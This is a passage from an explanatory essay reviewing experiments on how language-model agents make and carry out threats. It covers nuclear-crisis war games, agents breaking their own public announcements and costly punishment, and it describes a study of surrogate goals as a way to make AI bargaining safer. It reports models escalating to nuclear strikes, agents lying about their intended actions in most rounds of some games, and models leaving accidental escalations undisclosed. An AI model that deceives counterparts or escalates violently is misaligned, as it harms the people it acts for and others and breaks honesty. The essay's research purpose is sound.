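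Even the opponents that eased off did not really comply, since no model in any game chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender. Using nuclear weapons was no more persuasive than threatening to use them. Of the 28 turns on which a model launched a limited nuclear strike or made a graver nuclear move, only four led the opponent to de-escalate.

### Does credibility calm a conflict?

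Payne found that credibility could speed up a conflict instead of making one side back down. When Claude played itself, each side considered the other highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. Each believed the other would escalate and escalated in response.

This finding is based on a single game, and the other two models' games against themselves don't fit it well. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but neither used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini, which did not trust each other, reached the nuclear part of the scale on turn 1.

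Whether an agent is credible for restraint or for aggression may matter more than how credible it is. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents treated these announcements as credible and pressed their advantage, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six out of eight. A target that had studied only the games without a deadline would have badly misjudged GPT-5.2's behavior in games with one.

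### What the simulation leaves out

Carrying out a threat in Payne's simulation was often in the agent's own interest. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but an agent could still gain overall by escalating. By Schelling's test, many of the announcements were therefore closer to warnings than to threats.

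A model's reputation could also affect later turns, because its opponent had access to what it had announced and done earlier. In one scenario, the prompt included a warning that allies would defect if the model looked weak. On the last turn before a deadline, no later dealings remained within the game, but carrying out a threat could still serve a purpose other than punishment, because territory gained on that turn counted towards victory.

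Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until the following turn, so an announcement could influence only the opponent's later moves. In the demand game, by contrast, the target hears the threat before it answers.

An accident rule makes the most alarming results harder to interpret. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks happened this way. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of limited strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 had announced the limited strikes before choosing them, so the mismatch between its announcement and the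 attack was due to the accident rule.

Accidental escalations happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that they were unintended. Opponents treated them as deliberate, so an agent can lose its credibility without choosing to break its word.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

Keeping an announcement can leave an agent worse off even when the announcement is not a threat. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-round games. The prompt told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced. The model then chose its real action in private.

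On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 29 per cent for one of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Models departed from their announcements 73 per cent of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38 per cent of the time when they would gain at the group's expense.

In these one-round games, sticking to an announcement could be as unprofitable as carrying out a failed threat. But the experimenters assigned the announcements, and the prompt told the models to maximize their payout. An agent might be more inclined to carry out a threat it had made itself, or less inclined to consider only its payout if it hadn't been told to maximize it.

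In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, played the same six games for ten rounds. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted.

How often the agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 97 per cent of the time in a game where diners split the bill equally, so that anyone who orders an expensive dish passes most of the cost to the others, but only 15 per cent of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude's rates ranged from zero to 62 per cent and Llama's from 10 to 99 per cent. Where broken announcements were most common, the agents' private plans had already described over 90 per cent of the breaches, though a written plan may not reveal what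 produced the choice.

Breaking an announcement is not always selfish. In the restaurant game, groups of GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, which left each of them with a payoff of 2. Llama agents mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and they earned almost 3 each. Llama's behavior looks a little like an empty threat, since the agents didn't carry out an announced act that would have hurt the others, but the announcement set no condition and nobody had refused anything.

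At least some members of mixed groups did worse. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, while GPT-5.2 and Claude mostly ignored what anyone had said. A lone Llama agent in a group with four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each, and the gap persisted over the ten rounds. A model that trusts announcements might also be an easy target for threats, though the experiment didn't test this.

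Both experiments measure whether agents do what they said they would. But neither lets an agent accept a loss to hurt someone who has refused a demand, so neither tests whether agents carry out threats that have failed.

Somewhat newer models show a similar gap between words and actions. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents the result of a prisoner's dilemma round, let them apologise, and then asked for their next move. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. After being exploited, Mistral apologised but kept defecting, even when its opponent cooperated. This is not evidence that Mistral would retaliate at a loss to itself, because defecting is always the more profitable move in a prisoner's dilemma.

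### Will a language model pay to punish?

Some experiments do give language models the threatener's final decision, but without a threat beforehand. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran one-round games in which a player could pay to reduce the payoff of someone who had failed to cooperate. The punisher was the person who had been let down in one version and a bystander in another. The study compared standard models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model punished.

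| | Injured player punishes | Bystander punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI GPT-4o** | 13 | 98 |
| **OpenAI o1 (reasoning)** | 4 | 59 |
| **Google Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 100 | 100 |
| **Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning)** | 74 | 81 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 90 | 95 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning)** | 79 | 100 |

The injured player's choice more closely resembles the one a threatener faces after its threat fails. In that role, o1 came close to the backward-induction prediction, while Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time. If these rates carried over to the demand game, a target should refuse a demand from o1 and give in to one from Gemini. A target that knew only that it was facing an AI would have very little basis for deciding whether to give in.

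Reasoning reduced punishment by the injured player in every model family tested, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more than the standard versions as bystanders and in the ultimatum game. These results therefore don't show that reasoning makes models stop punishing.

How much a punisher must give up seems to affect models less than people. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a bystander watched someone divide 30 points with another player. The bystander had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as they had to give up more points. The models already punished at a high rate when the division was 16 to 14, and the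 number of points they had to give up generally affected them less.

The points were numbers in a prompt, so a model that gave up nine of them may have lost nothing it valued. In a proper test, punishing would make the threatener worse off by its own standards, which is easier to arrange with people and real money.

The models may also be repeating what they have read. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested, like people, rejected unfair ultimatum offers more often when researchers had induced sadness or disgust. It suggests this may be because the ultimatum game is so well known that the human results appear in the models' training data.

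Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment, in which people could send a threat before the other player chose, would be a good model for the missing test. Researchers would need to use unfamiliar payoffs and a single round, and compare how often an agent punishes after threatening to with how often it punishes after saying nothing.

### Surrogate goals

Even if AI agents do carry out failed threats, the people they act for may be able to limit the harm. In 2017 Tobias Baumann proposed giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from anything its owner cares about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the idea with a businessman, Bob, who has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the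 local market. The surrogate goal would work as follows:

1. Bob picks an act that would cost the rival just as much but would do him no harm, such as burning $100.
2. He makes his agent care about preventing this as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements.
3. The rival can now threaten to burn $100 instead, and the agent is exactly as likely to give in as it was before.
4. If the agent gives in, the outcome is the same as before. If it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the rival loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

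In the demand game, the harmless act would cost the threatener 1, like the original punishment. The target's agent would treat it as a loss of 6, although its owner would lose nothing:

| | Threatener gets | Agent acts as if its owner gets | Owner really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent complies** | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| **Agent refuses, no punishment** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent refuses, threatener carries out the harmless act** | −1 | −6 | 0 |

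Suppose the threatener is bound to punish refusals and the threat works nine times out of ten. The threatener gets 4.4 on average with either kind of threat. The owner's average loss falls from 3.3 to 2.7, because the punishment for the one refusal in ten no longer harms the owner. If the agent always refuses, the owner's loss falls from 6 to 0.

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, a term Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer used in 2022 for, roughly, changes to the agents' instructions that leave every owner at least as well off however the agents would otherwise have bargained. So Bob doesn't have to estimate how likely the rival is to threaten him, or how likely his agent is to give in. By contrast, a commitment to refuse every threat leaves the threatener worse off if it works, and in a commitment race it can leave both sides worse off.

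### Why would a threatener aim at the harmless act?

The threatener has to believe that the agent really cares about the harmless act. This is hard to prove, because the agent's owner has an obvious reason to pretend. Once the rival has threatened to burn its own money, Bob would be better off if his agent refused the demand, since only complying would leave him worse off.

Bob would now gain by dropping his earlier plan, like a threatener whose target has refused. If the rival expects this, it will threaten him with the advertisements instead. So the surrogate goal has to be a commitment that Bob can't secretly undo and that the rival can check, perhaps by reading the agent's code as in program equilibrium.

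Belief alone is not enough, because the threatener loses the same amount with either threat and both work equally often, so it has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of real harm. If it gave in to them 85 per cent of the time instead of 90, such a threat would be worth 4.1 to the threatener in the demand game, while the harmless threat would still be worth 4.4. But a threatener that had never heard of the surrogate goal would go on threatening real harm, and the owner's average loss would rise from 3.3 to 3.45.

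Reducing what the threatener loses by carrying out the harmless act would also give it a reason to switch, but it would make threats more attractive in general. If that loss were 0.5 instead of 1, a binding threat would be worth making whenever it worked more than one time in 11, instead of one time in six.

Some threateners would not switch, such as one that wants revenge and would get no satisfaction from burning its own money. Others might start making threats because of the surrogate goal. Someone who won't threaten to hurt people, because it is illegal or they think it is wrong, might be willing to threaten to burn $100, and the owner would then face a demand they would otherwise have avoided. The case for surrogate goals is strongest when the threatener cares only about getting what it demands and would have made a threat anyway.

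### Can language models adopt a surrogate goal?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can be made to respond to threats to burn money as it does to ordinary threats. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas.

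In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, while others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers changed the prompts to get more varied and sensible behavior, so the experiment provides little evidence about how language models respond to threats without instructions.

They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
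- Fine-tuning trained the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model specially trained to do the translation.

Fine-tuning came closest to reproducing the models' usual responses to ordinary threats, followed closely by the three-step method. The simple prompt did much worse. Separating the steps matters because the final prompt contains only the translated threat. A model that could see the original might reason that burning money wouldn't hurt its owner and refuse the demand, which is what a threatener would worry about.

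A surrogate goal can also affect decisions that don't involve threats. For example, an agent might waste effort campaigning against an artwork that involves burning banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 when they didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more often. The other methods had little or no effect on those tests. Taking side effects into account, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method.

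The models were old by the time the results came out in April 2026, because the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 two years earlier. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate many of the threats, so the three-step method produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Newer models may follow a simple prompt more reliably, which would narrow the gap between the methods.

The larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers wrote both kinds of threat themselves, so the results can't show whether another agent would believe that the model had the surrogate goal, or choose to target it. The model could also only give in or refuse. A real target might answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of its own, but it is not obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. To test the threatener's side, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents manage to extract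 with each kind of threat.
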